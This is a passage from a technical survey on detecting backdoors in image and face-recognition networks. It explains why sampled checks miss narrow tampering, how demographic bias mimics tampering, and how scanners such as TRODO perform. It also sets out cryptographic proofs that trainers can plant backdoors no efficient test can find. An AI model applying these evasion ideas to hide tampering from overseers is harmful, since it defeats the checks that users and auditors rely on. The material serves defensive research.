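Ordinary phrases can expose a tampered text encoder by chance. But a backdoor in a face network may affect only one person, so a defender who tests the network with ordinary photographs will find it only if that person appears in them.

### The chance of finding a small tampered region

Call the inputs whose embeddings the attacker has changed the tampered region, and suppose they make up a share p of the reference set. If the check recognizes every affected input it receives, one random draw misses the region with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding the tampering is therefore

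1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Inputs tested | Chance of finding it if p is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of finding it if p is zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 95.0% | 0% |
| 46,000 | 99.0% | 0% |

With 10,000 inputs, the defender draws one affected input on average but still misses the region 37% of the time.

If the targeted person is absent from the reference set, p is zero and more draws don't help. No number of LFW photographs would therefore have exposed the people whose embeddings Zehavi and colleagues shattered. A backdoor with a trigger also makes p zero, because ordinary pictures don't contain the trigger. DECREE avoids this problem by constructing a trigger patch instead of relying on the sample to contain one, so it can also work with substitute pictures.

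Detection also depends on how the defender pairs the photographs. The defender can detect a shattered class only by comparing two photographs of the target. If one photograph in 10,000 shows the target, only one random pair in 100 million will show the target in both photographs. Choosing a person first and then two photographs of that person raises the chance to about 1 in 10,000, but the defender needs to know who is in each photograph. To find two merged people, the defender needs photographs of both. A collection that covers a random 1% of a population has a 1% chance of including any one person and about a 0.01% chance of including a particular pair.

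### What a run of clean results rules out

If n draws reveal no fault, p is probably small. With 95% confidence it is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

so 30,000 clean results give a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the check catches only half of the affected inputs it receives, the limit doubles.

Suppose a defender tests two photographs of each of 5,000 people, chosen at random from a city of a million, and finds nobody shattered. The limit is 3 in 5,000, so up to 600 people in the city could still be shattered. If the attacker shattered only one person, the test had a 0.5% chance of including them. The clean result is good evidence against an attack on thousands of people, but almost no evidence against an attack on one. More photographs of each person wouldn't change this, because the test would still cover only 5,000 people.

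The limit also applies only to the collection from which the defender drew the inputs. If no kind of input is more than w times as common in use as in the reference set, the tampered region's share of the inputs in use is at most w times its share of the reference set. With a w of 50, the limit from the 30,000 clean results is 1 in 200 inputs in use. If the system receives a kind of input that the reference set lacks, w is infinite and there is no limit. An attacker can make the mismatch worse, since somebody who has paid to be unrecognizable will probably walk past the cameras more often than a random member of the public.

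### False matches in clean face networks

The opposite mistake is to take a clean network's weakness for tampering. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly measures such weaknesses in commercial face-recognition software. It sets each program's matching threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons between different people produce a match overall, then measures the rate of these false matches between people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that the rates differ between groups even when the photographs are good, because a program's similarity scores can be higher for one group as a whole than for another. Training data with too few members of a group can cause this. Strangers' embeddings are then too close together, so the network shows collapse even though nobody has tampered with it.

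According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), the best face recognition program in March 2025 made 358 times as many false matches for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. The rates were roughly 1 in 50 and 1 in 15,000. Suppose a defender looking for merged classes took 100 people from each group and compared every pair within the group, which is 4,950 comparisons per group. Although this program is clean, the defender should expect about 99 false matches among the women and probably none among the men.

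Such extreme ratios are partly noise, because narrow groups provide less data. Wrong names on visa photographs can also look like false matches. Averages over the ten best programs are more reliable. They show about 23 times as many false matches for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as many for women as for men, and 2.9 times as many for people over 65 as for people aged 20 to 35. However, the chief scientist of one leading company told the Federation that the differences between racial groups in practice are closer to a factor of 1.5. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* that the gaps remained in NIST's results that September.

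Training-data coverage is probably only part of the cause. As evidence that it plays a role, the Federation cites the finding that Western programs do better on Caucasian faces while East Asian programs do better on East Asian ones. But coverage is hard to judge by counting images. One face dataset has equal numbers of images from four groups, yet the faces in two of the groups consistently take up more of the frame.

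A clean baseline can also go out of date. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* (2025) reports that in NIST's tests, one supplier's false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over fell from 1.9% in 2018 to 0.5% in 2024. A defender who used the 2018 rate as the baseline would treat nearly four times the 2024 rate as normal for these women, and could overlook a real increase.

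### Failed matches caused by poor photographs

Divergence in face networks varies less between groups than false matches do. In 2019, NIST found that the rate of failed matches, where a program doesn't recognize that two photographs show the same person, often varied between groups by a factor of less than 3, while the rate of false matches often varied by factors of 10 to more than 100.

Failed matches depend more on the photograph. NIST's examples include underexposed pictures of people with dark skin and cameras not adjusted for very tall or very short people. The Federation reports that the leading program for police mugshots misses about 1 in 500 genuine matches between mugshots, but about 1 in 30 when it compares self-service kiosk photographs with visa photographs. A defender who set a limit on divergence using mugshots and then applied it at the kiosk would therefore get about 18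 times as many false alarms per comparison.

More photographs can often show whether an error comes from tampering or from the test images. A failed match caused by bad lighting should disappear with a better picture, whereas a shattered person's photographs still fail to match one another even when they are good. A false match between strangers may also disappear with other photographs of the same two people, although close look-alikes could keep matching. Comparing the pair in a second network would help with look-alikes, unless that network's training data has the same gaps as the first's.

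### Poisoned inputs and unfamiliar ones

Even a check that looks for instability directly can confuse the two. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) measured how much noise changes the output of a classifier that separates harmless network traffic from malicious traffic. The classifier receives the traffic as small greyscale images, with one pixel per byte. The researchers planted a backdoor so that a certain pattern of bytes made malicious traffic look harmless, and they left all Gmail traffic out of the training data. They then replaced each input's most important values with values from random malicious samples and recorded the change in the classifier's score for "malicious".

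With 100 values replaced, the score changed by about 225% for inputs with the trigger and by 25% to 75% for familiar kinds of traffic. It changed by about 150% for the Gmail traffic, which was harmless but unfamiliar. A defender who had seen only familiar traffic might reasonably set the limit at 100%, which would flag much of the Gmail traffic along with the attacks.

An earlier detector that also works by adding noise had an error rate of 32% on the usual traffic and 72% on Gmail. These experiments measure classifier outputs, not embeddings, but a feature extractor could plausibly behave the same way.

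An input isn't always unstable just because its category was missing from the training data. When the researchers left out traffic from the Tinba malware instead of Gmail traffic, the score for Tinba changed no more than the score for familiar traffic. Gmail samples mostly formed their own cluster, while Tinba samples were scattered among the other kinds, which may be why the classifier handled Tinba better. A list of the categories in a training set is therefore not enough to predict where a clean model will be unstable.

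### Using unfamiliar images on purpose

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) presents TRODO, a scanner that uses unfamiliar images to test classifiers for backdoors. TRODO measures a classifier's confidence, which is the probability the classifier gives to its most likely label. It doesn't use embeddings, so it can't scan a feature extractor that has no labels. The paper is still useful here because it reports how much the scanner's accuracy depends on the defender's images.

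A classifier with ten labels should ideally give each one a probability of about 0.1 when it sees a picture unlike anything in its training data. Mirzaei and colleagues argue that planting a backdoor leaves "blind spots", regions where the classifier treats unfamiliar pictures as familiar. A small, calculated change should then raise its confidence further than it would in a clean classifier. The scan works as follows:

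1. Take a set of clean pictures and distort each one with three harsh transformations in random order, so that it no longer resembles a normal member of any category. The pictures come from a sample of the training data if the defender has one, and otherwise from Tiny ImageNet.
2. Record the classifier's confidence in each distorted picture.
3. Change the pixels by gradient in ten steps to raise the confidence, keeping the total change below a limit ε.
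4. Calculate how much the confidence rose, on average over all the pictures.
5. Flag the classifier if the average is above a threshold.

The defender sets ε and the threshold using a separate classifier known to be clean. They set ε to the smallest change that raises this classifier's average confidence to 0.5. With ten labels, its confidence rises from about 0.1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.4. If the same amount of change raises a suspect classifier's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9, the gain of 0.8 points to a blind spot.

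The researchers support the method with two theorems about adversarial risk, which is the average rise in a network's output that a change of length α can cause. One considers data that differ from the training data by an amount s in one of their statistical moments, such as the mean. For small α, the risk on such data is at least

α(A|s| − B)

where A and B depend on the network and its training data but not on s. The other theorem covers linear models and an approximation of two-layer networks. If an attacker adds m poisoned examples with trigger t to n clean ones, the risk grows at least in proportion to (m/n)‖t‖. An attacker who poisons fewer examples or uses a fainter trigger therefore leaves a weaker guaranteed signal.

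The first theorem applies to clean networks as well as tampered ones, so it gives a reason to expect false alarms on unfamiliar inputs. TRODO can work only if tampering raises the network's sensitivity more than unfamiliar pictures alone do, which is why it needs a clean classifier for comparison.

### Accuracy with and without training-like images

For each of five image collections, Mirzaei and colleagues built 160 clean classifiers and 160 tampered with using eight kinds of attack. The table shows the share of classifiers that TRODO judged correctly when the backdoor made a classifier give every image with the trigger the same label. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

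| Classifier's training data | With some clean training-like images | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 91.2% | 80.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 82.7% |
| Traffic signs | 96.6% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 75.5% |
| Faces of public figures | 88.1% | 73.2% |
| Average | 90.7% | 79.4% |

Without training-like images, TRODO's error rate more than doubles, from 9.3% to 20.6%. Accuracy drops most on faces, by almost 15 points. The best earlier scanner averaged 79.3% accuracy, so TRODO's advantage on these classifiers comes entirely from having suitable images. On classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples, TRODO kept an advantage even without such images, scoring 77.0% compared with 72.3% for the best earlier scanner.

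These accuracies don't show how many of the errors were false alarms. An error rate of 9.3% means about 30 mistakes among 320 classifiers. If all 30 were clean classifiers, the false-positive rate would be nearly 19%.

TRODO did worse on models that other people had built. On six sets from the TrojAI programme, in which nearly half the models had backdoors, its accuracy ranged from 61.3% to 86.2%. When the researchers trained tampered classifiers to hide the rise in confidence, its accuracy fell from 90.7% to 87.1% if the backdoor sent all images with the trigger to one label, and from 87.5% to 75.9% if the wrong label depended on the original category.

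To adapt the method to a feature extractor, the defender would need another measure of familiarity, such as the distance from an image's embedding to the nearest embeddings of known images. Mirzaei and colleagues considered such a distance for classifiers but chose confidence because it always lies between 0 and 1. A distance has no natural halfway point like 0.5, so the defender would have to find a suitable limit for each extractor.

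### Images near to and far from the training data

In a further experiment, Mirzaei and colleagues replaced Tiny ImageNet with three other collections. They measured how far each collection lies from the classifier's training data with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. Each cell gives TRODO's accuracy and then this distance:

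| Classifier's training data | Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | House numbers (SVHN) | STL-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 94.6% / 67 | 92.3% / 118 | 70.9% / 134 | 91.2% / 108 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.7% / 145 | 82.6% / 92 | 96.8% / 76 | 91.0% / 72 |
| Traffic signs | 80.4% / 156 | 84.3% / 105 | 95.2% / 86 | 96.6% / 84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.5% / 138 | 74.3% / 124 | 82.0% / 91 | 86.7% / 79 |
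| Faces of public figures | 72.1% / 120 | 73.2% / 137 | 85.4% / 89 | 88.1% / 96 |

Nearer images generally work better, and distance accounts for a little over half of the variation in accuracy across the 20 combinations. No collection works well for every classifier. STL-10, for example, gives the best result in the table for CIFAR-10 classifiers but one of the worst for classifiers of handwritten digits. A defender who doesn't know what data a downloaded classifier was trained on can't tell which case applies.

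It isn't entirely clear what the experiment varied. Mirzaei and colleagues say that each collection supplied both the test images and the settings. If so, the Tiny ImageNet column should match the results without training-like images, but it matches the results with them. Perhaps the collections only changed ε and the threshold, in which case even these settings depend heavily on the choice of images.

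Near images help because they lie close to the boundaries between the classifier's categories, where a small change can raise its confidence. They still have to be unfamiliar, so step 1 distorts them harshly. Not every method needs near images. DeDe ranked most attacks about as well with mildly out-of-distribution images.

### Detectors that learn from other models

Some detectors learn from examples of clean and tampered models, so they must also work on models unlike those examples. Reese and colleagues tested this with detectors that research teams had submitted to three rounds of the TrojAI programme, in August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021. Each round used a different set of image classifiers. The evaluators ran each round's detectors on the models from the other two rounds and scored the results with a measure that penalizes confident mistakes most.

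Detectors often did well on models from their own round and poorly on models from other rounds. One team's August detectors worked well on the August models, but this success carried over only slightly to the December models, and they did poorly on the February models.

The same team's February detectors did well on the August and February models and reasonably well on December's, probably because the team had seen more kinds of model by then. Another team's February detectors did well on the February models but not on those from the two earlier rounds.

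The evaluators also found detectors that had partly memorized their examples. Three of one team's early submissions in February scored very well on the models they were trained on and poorly on hidden models from the same round. The team's next submission did worse on the training models and better on the hidden ones. Adapting a method to a different kind of data is harder still. Reese and colleagues report that a technique that works on images often fails on text, and that teams needed significant work to adapt their methods.

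*ArcGen* (2025) describes a detector designed to work on unseen network architectures. In one test, the detector's training images came from ten ImageNet categories that the suspect models had never used. Its area under the curve was up to 14% higher than that of MNTD, an earlier method that trains a network to recognize tampered models. This comparison shows which detector performs better under a mismatch, but not how much the mismatch reduces accuracy.

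### The kind of reference image and the number

Reese and colleagues also describe a tool that uses reference images to correct a tampered classifier's internal activity. With 300 images from the classifier's own domain, triggers still worked 17.8% of the time. With 300 from another domain, they worked 29.0% of the time, and the tampered classifiers' accuracy on clean images fell from 97.2% to 90.2%.

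The number of images mattered less. In a related test, the tool's accuracy at rejecting images with triggers was 81% with one reference image, 89% with 100 and 90% with 300. The reference images also have to be clean. When five of the 300 contained a trigger, the attack's success rate rose from 17.8% to 25.7%.

The format of the test images sometimes matters as well as their subject. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) looks for backdoors in networks that locate objects in pictures. It compares how often a network predicts each category with that category's frequency in the training data. A network trained mostly on pictures of cars may favour cars without any tampering, so the defender needs those frequencies to know what is normal. The test images must also have the format that the network's classifier was trained on, which for some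 designs means whole scenes.

A defender who tests a model on a supplier's servers has another reason to use realistic images. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) found that test inputs chosen for their sensitivity to tampering tend to look different from genuine inputs, so a dishonest supplier can recognize them and use the original model to answer them.

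## Tampering that is provably hard to find by testing inputs

Better reference images would prevent many missed backdoors and false alarms, but a trainer can plant some backdoors that no practical check would find, whatever images it used. Cryptographic proofs show that anyone who could detect this tampering could also solve a mathematical problem that most experts believe is infeasible to solve.

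### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define the term by comparing two training procedures. One is honest. The other produces a tampered model and a secret key, and whoever holds the key can make the model err on almost any input by changing that input slightly. A defender receives a model from one of the two procedures and runs a test that labels it clean or tampered. The test's advantage is

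recall − false-positive rate

A perfect test has an advantage of 1. A test that flips a coin, or flags every model, has an advantage of 0.

A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of n. A test that tried every possible key might still succeed, but it would take far too long.

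A backdoor is statistically undetectable if even a test with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage. The largest advantage any test can have is the total variation distance between the honest and tampered models. If this distance is 0.05, a test with a false-positive rate of 1% can detect at most 6% of tampered models.

Whether a defender can find a backdoor also depends on their access to the model. With query access, the defender can only send inputs and look at the outputs, which is all that model pairing and the masking detector need. With weight access, the defender can also calculate gradients, as DECREE does, or find the rank of a matrix. Anyone with the weights can also run the model, so a backdoor that can't be found with weight access can't be found with queries either.

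Neither definition gives the defender a clean copy of the same model to compare with.

### A backdoor that queries can't reveal

In their first theorem, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that a trainer can alter any classifier so that no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the original and altered versions differ. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a string of bits that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

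Every input has an affected input close to it, but affected inputs are so rare that random sampling would practically never find one. A gradient search can't find one either, because an almost correct signature has no effect that could guide the search, whereas DECREE can use the partial effect of an imperfect patch. The theorem also rules out every other efficient search, including any invented later.

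Suppose a defender compares the outputs for a million pairs of similar inputs. Unless one of those inputs contains a valid signature, all two million outputs are identical to the original model's, so any statistic calculated from them, such as the largest local sensitivity, is also identical. The theorem covers models that output a label or a single number, but the same argument should work for embeddings.

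Reading the weights may reveal this backdoor, because the trainer doesn't hide the part of the network that checks signatures. But the defender couldn't produce an input that activates it. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier backdoor in language models that is similarly infeasible to activate without the key but isn't fully hidden from someone who reads the weights.

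Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any neural network so that it gives the same outputs but gradient descent, the usual training method, never changes its weights. However, a developer who noticed that training had no effect would have good reason to be suspicious.

### Random Fourier features

The second theorem concerns a simpler kind of model, but it holds even if the defender can read all the weights. The model calculates m features of an input x,

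cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)), for i = 1, …, m

and predicts one of two labels from the sign of their weighted sum. These are called random Fourier features. The trainer draws the numbers in gᵢ from a normal distribution, draws bᵢ at random too, and never adjusts either. Training sets only the weights in the sum.

A dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor by changing only how the random numbers are chosen, while using the customer's data and otherwise following the prescribed training method. No efficient test can then detect the backdoor, even given the training data and every weight. The proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, such as estimating the length of the shortest vector in a high-dimensional grid of points. Encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on similar assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer of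 ReLU neurons, under a different assumption.

Adding the backdoor's key, a short vector, to an input flips the sign of essentially every feature. If the features were used as an embedding, the embeddings of the original and altered inputs would point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine near −1. The key changes only about d^ε of the d input values, where the trainer can choose a small ε. For an image with 76,800 values and ε = 1/4, that is about 17 values, ignoring constant factors.

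A defender who compared an input with exactly the right neighbour would see the divergence, but has no efficient way to find that neighbour. The proof is by contradiction. If an efficient program could detect tampered models by comparing neighbours, someone could use it to solve the lattice problem. They would take a set of numbers that might be either random or chosen by a dishonest trainer, build a model from them, and run the program on it to learn which kind they were. The same argument applies to any efficient program, whether it compares embeddings, follows gradients or examines the weights.

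The rank check would find nothing here, because the secret direction isn't missing and the variance along it is almost normal. The pattern is in where the values fall along that direction, so tests for unusual variance miss it.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built a working version of the backdoor, and their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models. They didn't test the lattice assumption. Passing a few tests is weak evidence that no efficient test exists, so that conclusion rests on the proof.

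This backdoor has a weakness in that the same key works on every input, so a defender who obtains an input and its altered copy can subtract one from the other to get the key. With the signature backdoor, seeing altered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones.

### Distant inputs with nearly equal embeddings

In July 2026 Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a result about collapse instead of divergence. It covers deep networks of the form

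F(x) = g(Ax)

where A is the first layer's weight matrix and g is the rest of the network. There are three conditions:

- A turns n input numbers into m numbers, with m much smaller than n. The trainer draws its entries from a normal distribution and then freezes them, so later training doesn't change them.
- The later layers are Lipschitz in both directions. For some positive α and β, the distance between g(u) and g(v) is always between α and β times the distance between u and v. The ratio β/α is the distortion.
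- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like the colour values in an image file.

The backdoor is a secret vector z with entries of +1 or −1, chosen so that Az is nearly zero. Since A(x + z) = Ax + Az, adding z to any input hardly changes the first layer's output. The upper limit on g keeps the final embeddings close too.

For example, suppose A has a single row, (0.91, 1.30, 0.42, 0.80), and z is (1, −1, −1, 1). Then Az is 0.91 − 1.30 − 0.42 + 0.80 = −0.01. The input (5, 3, 7, 2) has output 12.99. Adding z changes the input to (6, 2, 6, 3), which has output 12.98. All four entries of the input change by 1, but the output changes by only 0.01.

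A defender can try all 16 combinations of signs for four numbers, but 76,800 numbers have 2⁷⁶⁸⁰⁰ combinations, and the same signs have to make every row of A nearly cancel. If fractions were allowed, the defender could easily find a vector that A sends exactly to zero by solving m equations with n unknowns. The problem is hard because the inputs must be whole numbers in a fixed range. Bogdanov and colleagues again rely on the hardness of lattice problems.

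Honest models contain such vectors too. For one row, the chance that a random choice of signs gives a sum smaller than κ√n is roughly κ. For all m rows it is about κᵐ, so the expected number of suitable sign choices is roughly

2ⁿ · κᵐ

This reaches 1 when κ is about 2^(−n/m). A typical honest matrix therefore has some vector that makes every row cancel to about this degree. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such a vector, but the dishonest trainer knows one in advance.

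Even a defender with unlimited computing power therefore could not prove tampering by finding a pair of inputs with strangely close embeddings. An honest developer could also reveal the secret vector to prove that they trained the model, since nobody else could feasibly produce such a vector.

### How small a trace the backdoor leaves

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that the total variation distance between honest and tampered models is at most about √(m/n), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound limits how well any test can tell the two apart, even a test with full access to the weights and unlimited computing power.

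They also describe a simple test with an advantage of this size. The defender adds up the squares of all the numbers in A. For an honest matrix, the average total is mn. In a tampered matrix, each row has almost no component along z, which lowers the average total by about one per row, to about mn − m. The total's standard deviation is about √(2mn), so this difference is hard to see.

For an image with 76,800 input values and a first layer with 512 outputs, the tampering lowers the total by 512, while the standard deviation is about 8,870. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the test would flag about 51.2% of tampered models and 48.8% of honest ones, so it is useless for judging a single network. But if a supplier planted a separate backdoor of this kind in each of several thousand networks, the average of their totals would reveal the tampering.

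### What the trainer gains

The backdoor's strength is the smallest embedding distance that an efficient outsider can achieve between two different inputs, divided by the largest distance that the owner gets by adding z to an input. A strength of 1,000 means that the owner's pairs are at least 1,000 times closer together than any the outsider can find.

The guaranteed strength is at least of the order

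2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · distortion)

and so it grows exponentially with n/m, the factor by which the first layer compresses its input. For 76,800 input values and a distortion of 1, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, the formulas give:

| First-layer outputs, m | Limit on any test's advantage, √(m/n) | 2^(n/m) | Guaranteed strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.08 | 10⁴⁵ | 2 × 10⁴¹ |
| 3,840 | 0.22 | 1 million | 61 |
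| 7,680 | 0.32 | 1,024 | 0.04 |

More compression makes the backdoor both stronger and harder to detect. In the last row, the guaranteed strength is below 1, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the owner any advantage.

Extra layers weaken the guarantee because their distortions multiply. The networks in the theorem use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor instead of setting them to zero. With the commonly used factor of 0.01, each layer can multiply the distortion by 100. Even the strength in the first row would then fall below 1 at 21 layers.

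The earlier backdoor in random Fourier features is undetectable, but its strength by this measure is below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that an outsider without the key can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

The new backdoor is also limited in practice, because the theorem only pairs each photograph with a copy of itself that has a fixed noise pattern added. The owner can't use it to make photographs of two chosen people match, as merging does in a face network. A change of 1 in every colour value is invisible, and a good encoder should treat two such images as the same. The owner has to add a large multiple of the pattern before the match looks wrong. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a trainer could get other kinds of control.

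### Which networks the theorems cover

Most feature extractors in use don't meet the conditions. Developers normally train the first layer along with the others, which would tend to disturb the near-cancellation in Az. Ordinary ReLU can map different inputs to the same output, so the lower limit on distances fails. It also fails in FaceNet's last layer, which compresses 1,792 numbers into 512.

Failing these conditions doesn't make a network safe. The lower limit is needed only to prove that outsiders can't find equally close pairs. If a network has a frozen random first layer but ordinary ReLU afterwards, the backdoor still works and is just as hard to detect, though outsiders may be able to find other pairs that collapse in the later layers.

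*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to networks closer to those in use by proving computational undetectability for pre-trained image classifiers. The proof compares the tampered model with a copy of the original that has random noise added to its weights, so someone who had the original could notice the noise, even if they couldn't tell whether it hid a backdoor.

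These theorems also assume that the attacker controls more than the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only teach a model a secret rule through the labels of poisoned examples. If a model can learn the rule from those examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way.

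In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the trigger rule was easy, and both failed when it was cryptographically hard. The result is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. It also assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger, which are usually the hardest thing to get.

### What the small experiments show

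Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small encoder with a frozen first layer (784 inputs, 256 outputs) on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 greyscale pictures of clothing. A simple classifier built on its embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model, so the conditions still allow useful learning. When they added a scaled-up version of the secret pattern to a picture of an ankle boot, the embeddings of the original and altered pictures were much closer than those of two different boots.

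The experiment doesn't show that a backdoor of this size is undetectable. With these dimensions, √(m/n) is 0.57 and 2^(n/m) is about 8, so the formula guarantees a strength of only about 0.02. The researchers didn't calculate the actual total variation distance for this network.

They also tested how hard it is to find a planted vector in matrices with 100 inputs and 10, 20 or 30 outputs. The planted vector made the output 200 to 400 million times smaller than the best vector found by any of three search methods did. But this cancellation was far more extreme than an untampered matrix of this size would allow. With 10 outputs, the lowest κ one would expect is around 0.001, and the planted vector gave about 10⁻¹⁰.

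Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore tell that these matrices had been tampered with. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient tests would still fail, but they haven't proved it. If the trainer makes the cancellation extreme enough, a standard lattice method called LLL can recover the vector.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares methods that remove a backdoor without first detecting it to handwashing, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

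One earlier defence adds random noise to each input several times and averages the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this can protect against backdoors that change the input by much less than the noise does, but an attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger change. A malicious trainer can also corrupt the whole region around a chosen input, so that averaging over its neighbours gives the wrong answer more reliably. For example, noisy copies of a shattered person's photograph would mostly keep the wrong embedding.

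The 2024 methods query the model at random inputs far from the suspicious one. They build on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits, but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To compute 47 + 38, the user picks a random number, such as 60. The user asks the program for 47 + 60, which gives 07, and 38 − 60, which gives 78. Adding those results gives 85, the right answer, without asking the program for 47 + 38. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error unlikely.

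Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply the same idea to models whose correct outputs are close to a linear function. To check the output at x*, their method queries the model at two random points on a line through x*, fits a line to the two outputs, and calculates its value at x*. Suppose the correct function is 2x + 1, but an attacker has made the model return −50 at x = 3. The model still returns 3 at x = 1 and 5 at x = 2, so the fitted line gives the correct value, 7, at x = 3. Repeating the procedure and taking the median protects against the occasional corrupted point.

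The number of queries doesn't depend on n, the number of values in each input, and the method needs no labelled data. But extending the line can multiply small errors by about 20n. For an image with 76,800 values, that is a factor of 1.5 million, so an output accurate to within 0.1 would require a model accurate to within 0.00000007 at most other points. A second version reduces this growth if errors in the true labels are random and not malicious. For polynomials of degree d, the factor can be as large as (nd²)ᵈ, up to a constant.

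Another method produces a whole clean model, for tasks where the correct labels depend on a few strong patterns in yes-or-no inputs, as in a shallow decision tree. If the suspect model is accurate enough on average, it must contain those patterns. The defender extracts a list of them and remeasures their strengths on fresh, correctly labelled data. The model built from these measurements is essentially the same whatever the attacker did to the suspect model.

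None of these methods can yet repair a face or image encoder. They require the correct output to follow a simple rule based on the input, and nobody has shown that such a rule can determine identity from a photograph's pixels. A face's embedding also has no single correct value, because two clean networks can arrange the same faces differently. A classifier's labels may be nearly linear in the embeddings, but correcting the classifier wouldn't help if the embeddings are wrong.

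Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest a simpler remedy for backdoors hidden in a trainer's random numbers, which is to have the customer supply those numbers. If the first layer is frozen, the customer can generate its matrix, send it to the trainer, and check that the finished network contains the same one. This prevents the trainer from hiding a secret vector in that layer, but it doesn't protect the later layers. It also has to happen before training, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished encoder.
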